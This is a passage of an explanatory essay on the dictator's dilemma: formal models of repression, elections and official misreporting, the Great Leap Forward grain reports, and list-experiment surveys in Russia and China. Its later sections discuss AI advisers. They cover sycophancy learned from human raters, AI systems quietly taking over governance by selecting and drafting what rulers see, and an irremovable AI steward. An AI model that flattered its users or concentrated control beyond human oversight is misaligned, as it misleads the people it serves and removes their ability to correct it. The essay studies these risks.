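The 0.3 in the middle row is the chance that the ruler is unpopular (0.6) multiplied by the chance that an unpopular ruler hears cheers (0.5). The ruler's risk of falling is zero until q reaches 0.444, where it jumps to about 27 per cent. It then climbs to 33 per cent before dropping back to zero when q reaches 0.549.

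Wintrobe's inference therefore holds only in the middle band. A very repressive ruler learns the least from his subjects and is perfectly secure, although he pays to mobilise his forces every time, whether or not anyone was going to challenge him. A mild ruler can also be quite ignorant and still safe. When q is 0.4, a ruler who hears cheers has a 37.5 per cent chance of being unpopular, but the opposition won't act when that chance is below 40 per cent. His safety depends on what the opposition believes, so his own uncertainty does him no harm until the opposition is willing to challenge him.

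The dangerous band can also disappear. If k stays at 0.4 but p is above roughly 0.47, the opposition believes the cheers until repression is so high that mobilising is already easy. As repression rises, the ruler then goes straight from trusting the crowd to calling out the police, so only rulers whom people already suspected of being unpopular gamble.

Gehlbach and colleagues offer Ceauşescu as an example of a ruler who gambled and lost. Their model helps to explain his surprise, but otherwise he fits it badly. He had not relied on his popularity alone. The Caravan reports that his forces had already used tear gas and gunfire against the Timişoara protesters, and according to EBSCO's *Ceauşescu Is Overthrown in Romania*, the night before the rally he thanked the army and the Securitate, his secret police, for doing their duty. Once the crowd jeered, he knew he was unpopular, and in the model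 a ruler who knows this mobilises and survives, because mobilising always works. But in Bucharest the demonstrators regrouped when the authorities tried to disperse them, and, according to the columnist Serhii Pyvovarov, the army supported the uprising. Mobilising had also failed for the tsar in Petrograd.

The formula does show that the rally, which Ceauşescu broadcast live, was a poor idea, because he had almost nothing to gain if it succeeded. If a scripted crowd will cheer an unpopular ruler 95 per cent of the time, its cheers raise the chance that he is popular from 0.40 to only 0.41, whereas jeers reduce it to zero.

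Another simplification is that a single quantity, repressiveness, governs both q and π. A regime might frighten people into cheering without having reliable police, or it might keep good troops and let people grumble, which would give it the benefit of repression without the ignorance. *Calibrating the dictator's dilemma*, a replication that confirmed all the formal results, identifies this coupling as the model's main structural assumption. It also notes that the published article partly relaxes the coupling in an appendix, where the ruler receives intelligence that the opposition does not see.

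The model also treats the ruler's popularity as fixed, although violence against his subjects may well change it. Pop-Eleches and Way (2023), in *Censorship and the Impact of Repression on Dissent*, studied the effects of state violence after Moldova's 2009 protests and across a sample of countries from 2005 to 2016. Violence tended to increase support for the opposition where people had alternative sources of information, but often reduced it where the government censored heavily. So repression may be most dangerous to a ruler whose subjects can find out about it, and this danger exists even if he knows exactly what they think.

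### Elections that a ruler might lose

A ruler in the dangerous band needs to convince the opposition that he is popular. An unpopular ruler would lose an honest election, and a completely rigged one would convince nobody, so Gehlbach and colleagues look for the best election in between, which they call semicompetitive. The ruler decides in advance how closely the result will follow public opinion by letting some opponents stand or admitting observers to some cities.

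In the best design, a popular ruler always wins, and an unpopular one wins as often as possible while a victory still deters the opposition from challenging. In the example, with q at 0.5, an unpopular ruler who has heard cheers can win eight times out of nine. After a victory, the chance that he is unpopular is 0.40, which is no more than the cost of a challenge, so the opposition does not challenge. He falls only when he is unpopular, hears cheers and then loses the vote, so his risk of falling drops from 0.3 to 0.033. Because elections improve the gamble, he now prefers it to mobilising until q reaches about 0.772, instead of 0.549.

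The election keeps the ruler in office, but he learns little from it. Before the vote he thought there was a 57 per cent chance that he was popular, and a victory raises that to 60. He would learn from a defeat that he was unpopular, but in the model he has to decide whether to mobilise before he sees the result, so he finds out only as he loses office. Wojciech Jaruzelski in Poland and Augusto Pinochet in Chile both had to step down after votes they had expected to control.

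In other theories the ruler starts out better informed. Egorov and Sonin (2021), in *Elections in Non-Democracies*, assume that he already knows how popular he is and holds a fair election to prove it to everyone else. They find that rulers are less likely to hold fair elections if they repress the elite heavily, and more likely to if ordinary citizens have a lot to lose by protesting. *Authoritarian Elections* is closer to the case of an ignorant ruler. It argues that a ruler whom people think strong but unpopular will use a vote to gather information that he need not publish. If he turns out to be unpopular, he hides the real result and stays in office by fraud. A ruler can therefore use an election to learn how popular he is without telling his subjects, provided that voters trust the ballot to be secret and his own officials don't falsify the count before he sees it.

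A ruler who can hold elections may repress more than one who can't. Gehlbach and colleagues let the ruler choose how repressive to be, up to a limit set by such things as technology and the state's capacity. In the example without elections, he stops at 0.444, because going any further would reduce his average payoff from 0.81 to 0.55. He would go beyond that only if he could push repression past about 0.815, where mobilising people takes so little effort that he no longer cares whether anyone believes the cheers. With elections there is no sudden drop, and his payoff continues to rise slowly until repression reaches 0.5. A ruler whose limit lies between 0.444 and 0.815 therefore represses more when he can hold elections than when he can't.

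If his limit is between about 0.815 and 0.817, he would repress up to that limit without elections but only up to 0.5 with them. Above that range, he represses as much as he can in either case. The range can be wider for other values of p and k. When both are 0.3, it runs from about 0.53 to 0.60. Nobody has measured these quantities in a real country, so we can't use the model to predict which rulers would become milder if they held elections. But it does show that an election in a dictatorship is not in itself evidence that the regime is softening.

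Propaganda may have a similar relationship with force. In a rival model, Gitmez and Sonin (2023) find that persuasion works better when opponents face harsher punishment. If repression also removes the most sceptical citizens, the ruler can influence the rest more heavily.

Ceauşescu lacked some of these instruments. Romania held elections, but only candidates from an official front could stand, so a victory could not have convinced anybody that he was popular. The French parliamentary elections of 1863 were better evidence of Napoleon III's popularity, because his supporters won a strong but not unanimous vote against real, if limited, competition.

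### Buying loyalty

Wintrobe (2001), in *How to understand, and deal with dictatorship*, argues that successful dictators deal with the dilemma by repressing some groups and securing the loyalty of others, such as business, labour or an ethnic group.

Caplan (1999), reviewing Wintrobe's book, explains how a dictator can buy loyalty. Some firms pay their staff more than they could earn elsewhere, known as an efficiency wage, which gives them something to lose if they shirk. A dictator who overpays his supporters gives them the same reason to stay loyal, and this works even better for him because someone who falls out of favour has few opportunities outside the system the government controls. The ruler also wants to break up loyalties between his subjects, which might help them act together against him. Wintrobe interprets Stalin's terror as doing this by replacing Old Bolsheviks, who were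 loyal to the party or to one another, with an elite that Stalin had made himself.

Buying loyalty might make a ruler safer, but it also gives people a reason to feign affection, as the rewards that Simonides recommended to Hiero would. The threat to stop paying only deters disloyalty that the ruler can detect. In the model, payments may raise p, because some people come to like the ruler who pays them, but they probably raise q as well.

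Caplan has a different objection, which is that Wintrobe's account of self-interested exchange can't explain why rulers gain support by providing benefits that everyone receives. If a ruler builds a dam, the people downstream enjoy it whether they support him or not, so none of them has a selfish reason to support him. Leaders who build dams do seem to become popular, but Caplan thinks this is because people value expressing what they believe. If he is right, much of a ruler's support might be sincere gratitude, and more of it might survive a secret ballot than Wintrobe's theory would suggest.

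Wintrobe's wider theory also complicates the idea that repression makes rulers insecure. In Wintrobe (1990), *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian*, a "tinpot" dictator wants to stay in office while spending as little as possible on it and enjoy its luxuries, while a totalitarian one wants as much power over people as possible. A ruler can change the level of repression quickly, but loyalty takes time to build. When the economy declines and loyalty falls, a tinpot has to repress more to stay in office. *Purge to succeed* (1999), a review in Times Higher Education, reports Wintrobe's view that the Shah of Iran made the classic mistake of this type of ruler by relaxing repression as the economy got worse. Kuran also holds that the relaxation helped to bring the Shah down. A ruler in that position would have been safer with more repression, however little he knew about his subjects.

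The theory predicts that when the economy improves, a tinpot will repress less and a totalitarian ruler will use the extra loyalty to repress more. The evidence is disputed. Wintrobe wrote that two decades of spectacular growth in China had brought no relaxation of repression, but Caplan replied that Mao's successors had sharply curtailed the horrors of the Cultural Revolution.

### Do these models describe real dictatorships?

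The political scientist Adam Przeworski (2022), in *Formal Models of Authoritarian Regimes*, complains that models of this kind "just do not 'feel right'" to someone who has lived under such a regime. The rulers in these models only repress, censor and persuade, while real autocrats also provide services such as rubbish collection and road repair, and sometimes make people richer. Average incomes in China have risen sixfold since 1978, and Przeworski finds it hard to believe that the Communist Party owes its support to clever management of information. He also retracts his earlier claim that dictators are dictators because they can't win elections, since some autocracies must have been widely popular for at least part of their history.

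As an example of the standard view, Przeworski quotes the opening of an earlier paper by Gehlbach and colleagues, in which autocrats keep power by manipulating information and by repression. Their model of the dilemma doesn't treat all support as fake, since it explicitly allows for a popular ruler. But the ruler can't do anything to become more popular. His p is fixed, and he can only manage what others believe about it. Some other models come closer to what Przeworski wants. In Guriev and Treisman (2020), *A theory of informational autocracy*, citizens judge whether their leader is competent partly from their own living standards, which are harder to fake than news reports. Przeworski replies that such work still treats prosperity as a signal about the ruler, when people may simply want to be prosperous.

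He also doubts that crowds matter as much as modellers suppose. Only about one in eight authoritarian breakdowns results from mass protest, although he adds that protests and splits within the elite often reinforce each other. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) surveys theoretical work on palace coups and collapsing coalitions as well as revolutions. A ruler's popularity with the public presumably matters less when his own generals challenge him, so a model that makes public opinion decisive may exaggerate the danger of not knowing it.

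Przeworski's most awkward point for the subject is that people may not know what they themselves believe. He tells a Polish joke about a Communist Party meeting where everyone except Comrade Kowalski has given an opinion on American imperialism. When the secretary asks whether he has one, Kowalski says that he does, but he doesn't know whether he agrees with it. Przeworski also recalls a dean in Havana who taught Marx's *Capital* because it was on the syllabus. When a friend of his asked her whether she thought it was true, she plainly did not understand the question.

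If people in a dictatorship are often like the dean, there may be no hidden opinion behind the public one for a ruler to discover. Fear can become a habit that people no longer notice. A voter in a secret ballot would still have to mark something, but her answer might change within weeks if she heard other arguments or saw that another government was possible. Other people knowingly hide their opinions, like the Iranian bureaucrats who mocked the Shah's celebrations at home and kept quiet at work. So q, the chance of false cheers, combines conscious liars with people who have never asked themselves whether they support the regime, and the two groups may behave very differently when the regime weakens.

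Repression can be popular. Przeworski mentions mass support for the Stalinist purges, the Cultural Revolution and the antisemitic campaign in Poland in 1968. A ruler who persecutes a disliked minority may win genuine support from everyone else, which would make him more secure without making their applause less sincere.

### A ruler whom nobody can overthrow

The ruler in the model is invincible if k is greater than 1, because the opposition would then lose more by mounting a challenge than it would gain from power. The opposition therefore never acts, even after the crowd has jeered, and the ruler never has to mobilise. This makes him secure but no less ignorant, because k does not appear in the formula for the posterior. With p at 0.4 and q at 0.5, there is still a 43 per cent chance that the people cheering him would rather have somebody else.

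A ruler who cannot be overthrown also has no selfish reason to find out what people think of him. In the model, popularity affects the ruler's payoff only because an unpopular ruler can fall. Once he can't, even a perfect opinion poll would be no use to him. An AI steward would need some other reason to value knowing what people want, and its makers presumably intend it to have one.

Przeworski recalls that most Poles opposed the Communist government but believed that the Soviet army would never let it fall, so it made no difference how many of them there were. Their numbers began to matter only when it became clear that the Soviets would not or could not intervene. People who are sure that nothing can change may stop protesting, and perhaps stop thinking about what they would prefer, even if nobody threatens them again. Under a steward that no one could remove, a lack of protest could reflect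 contentment, resignation or dislike.

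## How do officials and advisers distort what reaches the ruler?

The ruler of a large country hears directly from few of its citizens. Most of what he knows about harvests, factories and armies passes from county officials to provincial governors to ministers before it reaches him. An official with no opinion of the regime may still report a false figure, because the figure will affect his promotion, budget or safety. Most of the distortion in a hierarchy is therefore knowledge falsification, which can occur even when citizens say what they think.

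### Yes-men

A boss often can't measure what a worker produces, so he has to base pay on his own impression of the work. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows that this gives the worker a reason to conform to the boss's opinion, since a report that matches what the boss already believes looks like good work. The problem arises even when the boss is neither vain nor cruel, because he still has to give people a reason to make an effort.

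Suppose a minister believes the harvest is 140, while a governor has seen that it is 100. The governor expects the minister to judge him by how closely they agree, so he moves three-quarters of the way toward the minister's figure and reports 130. A minister who knew about this habit could work backwards from 130 and recover the true figure. But the governor has to guess what the minister believes. If he guesses 144, he reports 133, and the minister's same correction gives 112 instead of 100, so an error of 4 in the governor's guess causes an error of 12 in the minister's estimate.

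Errors like this can go in either direction. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) points out that the supervisor in Prendergast's model allows for his subordinates' conformity. He loses information but does not become systematically too optimistic. Prendergast also finds that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay altogether to keep its workers honest. A ruler who judges his officials harshly may get them to work harder but report less honestly.

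Advisers can slant their advice even when they have no wish to please. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser who shares his principal's preferences among projects but gives no weight to the value of rejecting them all. It shows that such an adviser sometimes recommends the better-looking project even when both of them would be better off with another. For example, an adviser might know that repairing old canals would do the most good, but recommend an impressive dam because he fears the ruler would find the canal plan too dull to approve.

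### Loyal ministers and able ones

A ruler could try to solve the problem by appointing more competent ministers, but they are also more dangerous. Egorov and Sonin built what Gehlbach describes as the first model of this trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In their model, a competent vizier is better at judging which plots against the ruler would succeed. Suppose that one plot in four would succeed and that joining a failed one means death. A vizier who can't tell which plots would succeed stays loyal because the odds are bad, while one who can tell waits for a good plot and joins it. Rulers, especially weak ones, therefore choose mediocre ministers, who are presumably also worse at judging harvests.

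*Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), written by one of the model's two creators, calls it a "toy model", good for showing roughly how something works but poor for forecasts. The model may also be wrong about why capable generals threaten a ruler. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* argues that dictators fear a capable army mainly because it often survives a change of regime, and so has little reason to save the ruler from an uprising. Either way, the ruler has a motive to surround himself with less capable people, who would struggle to tell him the truth even if they wanted to.

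### The ratchet effect

Unlike most yes-men, Soviet factory managers often had a reason to make things look worse than they were. Planners tended to set next year's target by adding something to this year's output, and a manager who missed the target lost his bonus. If a factory with a target of 100 tractors could make 120, a manager who made all 120 would get his bonus, but next year's target might be 120 or more, and a single broken machine would then make him miss it. So he would make 102 and not report that the factory could make more. Economists call this the ratchet effect, because targets go up easily and hardly ever come down.

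The planners' count of 102 tractors is accurate, but they are wrong about how many the factory could make, and no audit of its output would correct that mistake.

Farmers who expect a good harvest to raise next year's levy have the same reason to hold back. According to Fan and colleagues, China's government dealt with this in 1955 by estimating a normal yield for each piece of land and fixing the levy for three years, so that peasants who grew more did not have to sell more to the state. In 1958 it abandoned the rule and based the levy on officials' predictions of the coming year's harvest.

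### Small lies in a long chain

Small exaggerations compound as a report passes from one official to the next. Suppose a village harvests 100 tonnes of grain and the report passes through five levels of officials, each of whom adds 10 per cent. The ruler is told the harvest was 100 × 1.1⁵, or about 161 tonnes. He orders a levy of 30 per cent, which seems moderate, but the village must hand over 48 tonnes from its actual harvest of 100. It keeps 52 tonnes instead of the 70 it would have kept if the report had been accurate.

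The ruler could discount every report by 38 per cent, which would turn 161 back into 100. That works only while officials at all five levels keep the same habits. If they learn of the discount, they can inflate their figures further, and no single discount can correct a chain in which some officials boast and some managers hide capacity.

Vakhtang Putkaradze (2024), a mathematician, asks how such lies develop over time, in a paper that takes its title from Wintrobe's dilemma. He writes v for the gap between the country's actual performance and the ruler's plan, and e for the part of the gap that advisers conceal. The ruler sees only v − e and corrects what he sees:

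- dv = α(−v + e)dt + σdW
- de = −k g(e, v)dt

Here α is the strength of the ruler's corrections, σdW stands for random shocks such as bad weather, and k sets how fast the lying grows. If steel output is 20 below plan and advisers hide 15 of that, then v is −20, e is −15, and the ruler sees a shortfall of 5. He corrects until the visible shortfall disappears, which happens when v equals e and output is still 15 below plan. As e falls further, output falls too, and the ruler still believes he is close to his target. In Putkaradze's results, control works well for some months or a year and then decays over many years.

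That decline depends heavily on the assumption that g is never negative, that is, that advisers never lie less than before. Putkaradze defends the assumption by pointing out that an adviser who suddenly became honest would seem to report a disaster, and would have to explain it or lose his post. When he lets advisers correct themselves while the gaps are still small, the system becomes more stable. He also fits the model to Soviet grain production from 1928 to 1940, but Soviet farming changed so much in those years, above all through collectivisation, that a good fit is weak evidence that lying caused the pattern.

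### Grain reports in the Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to rapidly industrialise China and increase its harvests. The famine that followed killed between 16 and 30 million people, according to estimates that Fan and colleagues cite. Their study is the closest quantitative examination of how false reports contributed to the famine.

On 8 June 1958 village officials in Henan province claimed a record wheat yield of about 15 tonnes a hectare. Within three days officials elsewhere had claimed a higher one. By September Guangdong was claiming a rice yield of about 450 tonnes a hectare, dozens of times what a very good paddy produces. All 22 provinces in the study's table overstated their output that year. Jilin overstated its output the least, by 13 per cent, while Shandong reported 50 million tonnes after harvesting about 12 million.

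Leaders in Beijing did not believe all of this. In November the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, Tan Zhenlin, sent Mao an estimate that allowed for exaggeration. He put the national harvest at 425 million tonnes and guaranteed 375 million in the worst case. Later recalculation put the harvest at 200 million. Mao's advisers knew the reports were too high but not by how much, and even their worst case was 88 per cent too high.

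The leaders began to worry about what to do with the surplus. They let the area sown with grain shrink by about a tenth in 1959 and exported a net 4.16 million tonnes of grain, the most in any year of the 1950s or 1960s. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) cites figures showing that the state took 40 per cent more grain in 1959 than in 1957, while output fell by 13 per cent. The state had normally taken a little under 30 per cent of the harvest. If its share started at 30 per cent, those changes would have raised it to about 48 per cent of the real harvest, as in the example of the five officials, although some of that grain went back to the villages.

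Beijing had few other ways to find out. The state had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal a shortage. Newspapers printed the records, and local officials staged leaders' inspection tours of the fields. Xue Muqiao, the head of the national statistics bureau, advised his provincial directors to report whatever pleased their provincial leaders but to keep the real figures in case the central government asked for them later.

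There is no direct record of what Mao knew in 1959, so Fan and colleagues infer it from how central and provincial officials moved grain. Beijing decided how much grain left each province. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the grain they had collected to sell back to hungry villages. If both levels knew about the famine, both should have responded to it. The table gives the estimated response, in tonnes, for every 100 tonnes that a province's harvest fell below its 1955–57 average.

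| Year | Change in grain leaving the province | Change in grain sold back to villages |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | −28 | +22 |
| 1956 | −29 | +26 |
| 1959 | +4 | +15 |
| 1960 | −4 | +11 |
| 1961 | −12 | +5 |

The 1959 and 1960 figures for grain leaving the province are too small to distinguish from zero. Beijing had taken less grain from the provinces that suffered when floods ruined harvests in 1954 and 1956, but it did not do so in the two worst years of the famine. Provincial officials were already returning grain in those years, often without telling Beijing. Fan and colleagues also find no relief from Beijing before 1961 when they use three other measures of the famine's severity, two based on deaths and one on births.

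The inference depends on the assumption that Beijing would have acted if it had known. Fan and colleagues argue that letting millions of peasants die would have threatened Mao's power, since they were its base, and that he did eventually reverse course. In October 1960 he learned that at least a million people had died in a single prefecture. He then sent even his bodyguards to their home villages to report what they saw, which suggests that he no longer trusted his colleagues.

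But some warnings had reached Mao. A few local officials reported shortages in 1959, and the central government told them to find a solution themselves. Some months later they reported that they had, though the famine had got worse. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a long letter that year attacking the false yield reports, and Mao purged him. The grain transfers don't show whether Mao did not know about the famine or had made it dangerous to tell him.

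### Other explanations of the famine

Meng, Qian and Yared, in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61*, find that China produced almost three times as much food in 1959 as its people needed to survive, and that the regions producing the most per person had the highest death rates. Their explanation doesn't require officials to have lied. A central planner who can't easily collect new information sets levies from past harvests, so when output falls everywhere, the planner takes too much from the most productive regions. Fan and colleagues reply that the same system had adjusted perfectly well in 1954 and 1956. That is a reasonable reply, but a nationwide fall in harvests is harder to detect than a flood on the Yangtze, and much harder to relieve, because other provinces can't make up the shortfall as they can after a flood.

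The exaggeration may also have started at the top. *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine* (Liu and Zhou, 2017) compares counties that the central government had assigned different yield targets because of their location. Targets one standard deviation higher were associated with 18 more deaths per thousand people in 1960. An official with an impossible target already knew what figure his superiors wanted him to report. *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962* (Bramall, 2012) describes a revisionist school that places responsibility for the famine on Mao and the party leadership rather than on the weather or overzealous local officials.

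He and Wu tested whether fear drove the officials. In 1957 Mao invited criticism of the party, received far more than he wanted, and had nearly half a million people branded as "rightists". He and Wu counted the victims in about 1,400 counties. A county with 226 victims was about 11 percentage points more likely than one with 55 to lose so much grain that its people fell below a subsistence ration, and its famine death rate was about 8 per cent higher. There was no such link for two earlier purges that had nothing to do with grain policy.

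Fear seems to have made officials seize more grain, but the evidence that it made them lie is weaker. The same difference in victims raised a county's chance of announcing a miraculous yield in the *People's Daily* by only about 2 percentage points in a given year, and the estimate is barely significant. Ambition may explain the false announcements, since Mao promoted his keenest supporters.

A study that He and Wu cite estimates that excess deaths in 1960 would have been 27 per cent lower under the levy rules of 1957. Most of the deaths therefore had other causes, including the collapse of the harvest, although false reports also encouraged the exports and delayed the relief. The exaggeration in national output fell from 88 per cent in 1958 to 59 per cent in 1959, and in 1960 some officials began to admit to modest declines, whereas Putkaradze's model requires the lying to keep growing.

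### The deer at court

Peng's letter told Mao something that many officials already knew, and his punishment taught them not to repeat it. The Qin chancellor Zhao Gao taught his court the same lesson on purpose. In the historian Sima Qian's account, which *The Chancellor Trap* quotes, Zhao Gao called a deer a horse. The Second Emperor laughed, asked whether the chancellor was mistaken, and then asked the officials around him. Some kept silent, some said it was a horse, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had the officials who said it was a deer prosecuted in secret.

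Zhao Gao had to tell an absurd lie for his test to work. If he had misstated the size of a distant army, an official who agreed with him might have been misinformed. Nobody mistakes a deer for a horse, so an official's answer showed only whom he feared. After the prosecutions, all the officials would presumably have said "horse", so a second test would have revealed nothing.

The emperor also heard the officials' answers. He could have concluded from them that part of his court feared the chancellor more than it feared him, but he was trying to find out what the animal was. Sima Qian wrote about a century later, under the dynasty that replaced the Qin, so the scene may be embellished.

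### AI as the adviser

*The Chancellor Trap* uses this history to argue that rulers can lose power to AI without any rebellion. They would keep the right to decide, but a system that selects documents, summarises them and drafts replies would do the governing. The paper gives two further examples from later dynasties. Tang emperors used eunuchs as messengers to get military orders out quickly, and the eunuchs gradually came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. Even an accurate famine report can't influence a campaign the emperor has already approved. The first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to keep all power for himself, but the paperwork was too much for one man. Secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each document, and the emperor usually approved it.

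Software can fill all of these roles. A search system ranks documents by how closely they resemble the question and shows the user only the top few. A language model writes a fluent draft, but checking it can take a person as long as writing it would have. In 2023 an American lawyer filed a brief that cited precedents ChatGPT had invented.

The paper's statistical evidence is much weaker than its historical evidence. The test covers ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, with 80 observations. When a country put more of its public services online, a public database became less likely to record any AI failure there in the following year. The main estimate is not statistically significant by the usual standard, and a version that is significant uses only six countries. Online services are also a poor stand-in for AI advisers. The paper acknowledges that an absence of recorded failures could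 mean that failures were hidden or that there were fewer of them.

Its comparison between Zhao Gao's court and the training of language models is more useful. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train the model to produce the kind they favor. The human rater has the same role as the boss in Prendergast's account of subjective evaluation. If raters like to hear that they are right, the model learns to agree with them, which researchers call sycophancy. *The Chancellor Trap* cites experiments from 2022 and 2023 in which models agreed with users' false statements and adjusted their political views to suit the user. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users too much, and blamed its reliance on their short-term feedback. The early experiments tested models now several generations old, so they establish the mechanism but not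 how strongly a current model would flatter a head of state.

A ruler can test an AI adviser, as he never could a minister, by asking it the same question in two separate conversations, hinting at a different opinion each time, and comparing the answers. If the answers follow his hints instead of the facts, the model is telling him what he wants to hear. The test fails when the model has the same bias in every conversation, for instance because everyone who rated its answers during training shared a belief.

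### A steward and its subordinates

An AI steward that measured harvests by satellite would not need five levels of officials to report them. Exaggeration would no longer compound from level to level for anything the steward could measure itself. If no minister could overthrow it, the steward could also appoint the ablest people. And an official would gain nothing by echoing its harvest estimate if it was going to check both figures against the fields.

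Direct observation helps less with the ratchet effect. The steward would see that the factory made 102 tractors, not how many it could have made. It might estimate the hidden capacity by comparing similar factories, unless all their managers were holding back. In that case it would have to promise not to raise the target, as China did for three years, and the managers would have to believe it. Records might not help much either. Xue Muqiao's directors could safely keep genuine figures because nobody in Beijing looked at them, but officials who knew that a steward read every ledger might never write down the true number.

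Satellite images can't settle many questions, such as whether a school is good or a reform will work. For those, the steward would have to rely on the judgment of officials or citizens, who may have their own reasons to mislead it. If it used subordinate AI systems and selected them by how good their advice seemed, it would be training yes-men, just as human raters do. Several copies of one model might also make the same mistake, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

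The problem of the viziers could also return. Gehlbach and two co-authors are developing a model in which the ruler's agent can try to become the ruler. A steward safe from any human revolt might still worry about a subordinate system nearly as capable as itself, and choose weaker ones that are easier to check.

If people kept a formal right to overrule the steward, they would be in the Ming emperor's position. They would decide whether to approve its policies by reading documents it had selected and drafts it had written.

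## How much do people under real rulers conceal?

A ruler who distrusts his officials can have pollsters question people directly. The answers are often favourable. In February 2026, 72.2 per cent of Russians told the Levada Center, a Russian polling organisation, that they supported the actions of their armed forces in Ukraine, according to Russia Matters' *Levada Poll Shows Rising Support for Peace Talks, But Devil In Details* (2026). In China, 94.6 per cent of respondents to the 2018 World Values Survey expressed trust in the national government. To find out how many of these people mean it, researchers can try to design questions that people can answer without putting themselves at risk.

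Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, list four conditions that must all hold before fear or embarrassment distorts a respondent's answer. She has somebody in mind, such as the interviewer, her husband or the police. She believes that person could find out or guess her answer. She thinks she knows which answer that person wants, and she expects to suffer somehow for giving a different one. A secret ballot removes the second condition, and some survey methods try to do the same.

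### Counting without naming

The best known of these methods is the list experiment, in which people say how many items on a list they agree with, but not which ones, so no single answer exposes them. In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) describe one they ran in Russia in January 2015. They divided about 1,600 people at random into two groups. The first group saw the names of three party leaders, Vladimir Zhirinovsky, Gennady Zyuganov and Sergei Mironov, and said how many they supported. The second group did the same with a list that also included Vladimir Putin.

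The first group supported 1.11 politicians on average and the second 1.92. Because chance alone decided who saw which list, the two groups should have liked the first three men about equally, so Putin's name accounts for the difference:

1.92 − 1.11 = 0.81

Each supporter of Putin adds one to the count and everyone else adds nothing, so this implies that 81 per cent supported him. When interviewers asked directly, 86 per cent said they did, but the five-point gap could easily be due to chance.

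Someone who answers "two" doesn't reveal whether Putin is one of them, but someone who sees all four names and answers "none" reveals that she doesn't support him. If a tenth of the group shown four names supported none of them but said "one" to be safe, the group's average would rise by 0.1, and the list would overstate Putin's support by ten percentage points. Researchers therefore try to choose items so that few people will accept all of them or reject all of them. That is hard in Russia, where most politicians are unpopular, although Frye and colleagues found little sign that such false answers had distorted their results.

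The subtraction also assumes that adding Putin does not change what people say about the other three. If Zhirinovsky looks worse beside Putin, or if people count a longer list less carefully, the 0.81 will include that change too.

Lists are also much less precise than direct questions, because the count depends on what people think of Zhirinovsky and the others as well as Putin. The margin of error was one or two points on the direct question's 86 per cent and about ten on the list's 81 per cent. To make the list as precise, Levada would have had to interview tens of thousands of people. According to *Errata*, a note of corrections to the article by Blair and colleagues, a list becomes the better choice when misreporting shifts the direct answer by more than 5.6 points in a survey of 1,000 people, or more than 3.9 points in a survey of 2,000. Other methods that hide individual answers, such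 as randomised response, involve a similar trade-off.

### The Chinese surveys

Truex (2025), in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, concludes that Chinese citizens express extremely high support for the regime and probably exaggerate it. The table shows how far stated support fell in several surveys when researchers used list experiments.

| What people supported or trusted | Survey | Direct question | List |
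|---|---|---|---|
| Central government | 2012–13, face to face | 92% | 88% |
| Central government | 2018, online | 90.4% | 76.7% |
| Local government | 2018, online | 72.3% | 67% |
| Ending the president's term limit | 2018, online | 59.6% | 37% |
| Xi Jinping's leadership | 2020, online | about 95% | 65–70% |
| China's system of government | 2020, online | 85–89% | just over 50% |

The 2018 figures come from *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang 2022), which surveyed 1,602 people between April and June 2018, soon after China abolished the term limit. The 2020 figures come from two surveys of about 2,000 people each, in June and November, with quotas for age, gender, income and province to match the census. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg 2018) also surveyed people online and found gaps of 16 to 22 points on four common measures of support. Its wealthy,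 urban, female and younger respondents concealed the most.

It's hard to say why the 2012–13 survey found so much less concealment. People may have become more afraid since then. Or the list may have failed to protect respondents. Interviewers visited them in person, and others could check some of the items on the list, such as attending a sports match every week. Interviewers in China have also reported seeing people count list items on their fingers. If the list did fail, the small gap would mean that people were still hiding something. The online surveys had no interviewer, but people might worry that the state monitors what they type, and online samples tend to be younger and better educated than the country as a whole.

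The gaps also vary by topic. In Nicholson and Huang's survey, people overstated their trust in local government by 5 points, their trust in the central government by 14, and their support for ending the term limit by 23. This fits with how Chinese people usually criticise local officials much more freely than national leaders. The estimates are rough, though. The margin of error on the list figure for local government was at least 17 points in each direction, so the first two gaps might be the same size.

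Fear may not be the only reason for the overstatement. Nicholson and Huang measured self-monitoring, the degree to which people adjust their behaviour to make a good impression. People who scored high on it exaggerated their trust in the central government significantly more than others did, but did not differ significantly from others in how much they exaggerated their trust in local government or their support for ending the term limit. Some people may profess trust in Beijing out of good manners, whereas the term limit was a dangerous subject. People with high incomes overstated their support on all three topics, perhaps because they had more to lose.

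In the 2020 surveys, direct questions exaggerated support for Xi and gave a misleading picture of who supported him. When asked directly, the Han majority seemed slightly less enthusiastic about him than ethnic minorities did. In the list experiments, support was about 20 points higher among Han respondents than among minority respondents. Minorities face much harsher repression, which probably explains why they claimed so much more support than they felt.

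A ruler who relied on direct questions could also draw the wrong conclusions about his policies. Li, Lü and colleagues (2026), in *The shadow of social desirability bias*, analysed 12,156 people's answers to a list experiment, which interviewers had carried out face to face as part of a national survey in 2015. They compared these with answers to a direct question from a separate survey in 2014. The list experiment put trust in county officials at 23.4 per cent, while the direct question put it at 37.8 per cent. The size of the gap depends partly on the researchers' decision to count answers of 6 and above as trust on the direct question's scale from 0 to 10.

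They were mainly interested, however, in whether welfare programmes win people over. When asked directly, people with health insurance or a pension expressed more trust in officials than people without. In the list data, that difference disappeared. Lists are imprecise, so a small effect could be hard to detect, but the estimates were close to zero or negative. If the lists are right, a government that relied on ordinary polls would think its programmes were increasing trust when beneficiaries had only become more likely to say they trusted officials.

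### A purge in Shanghai

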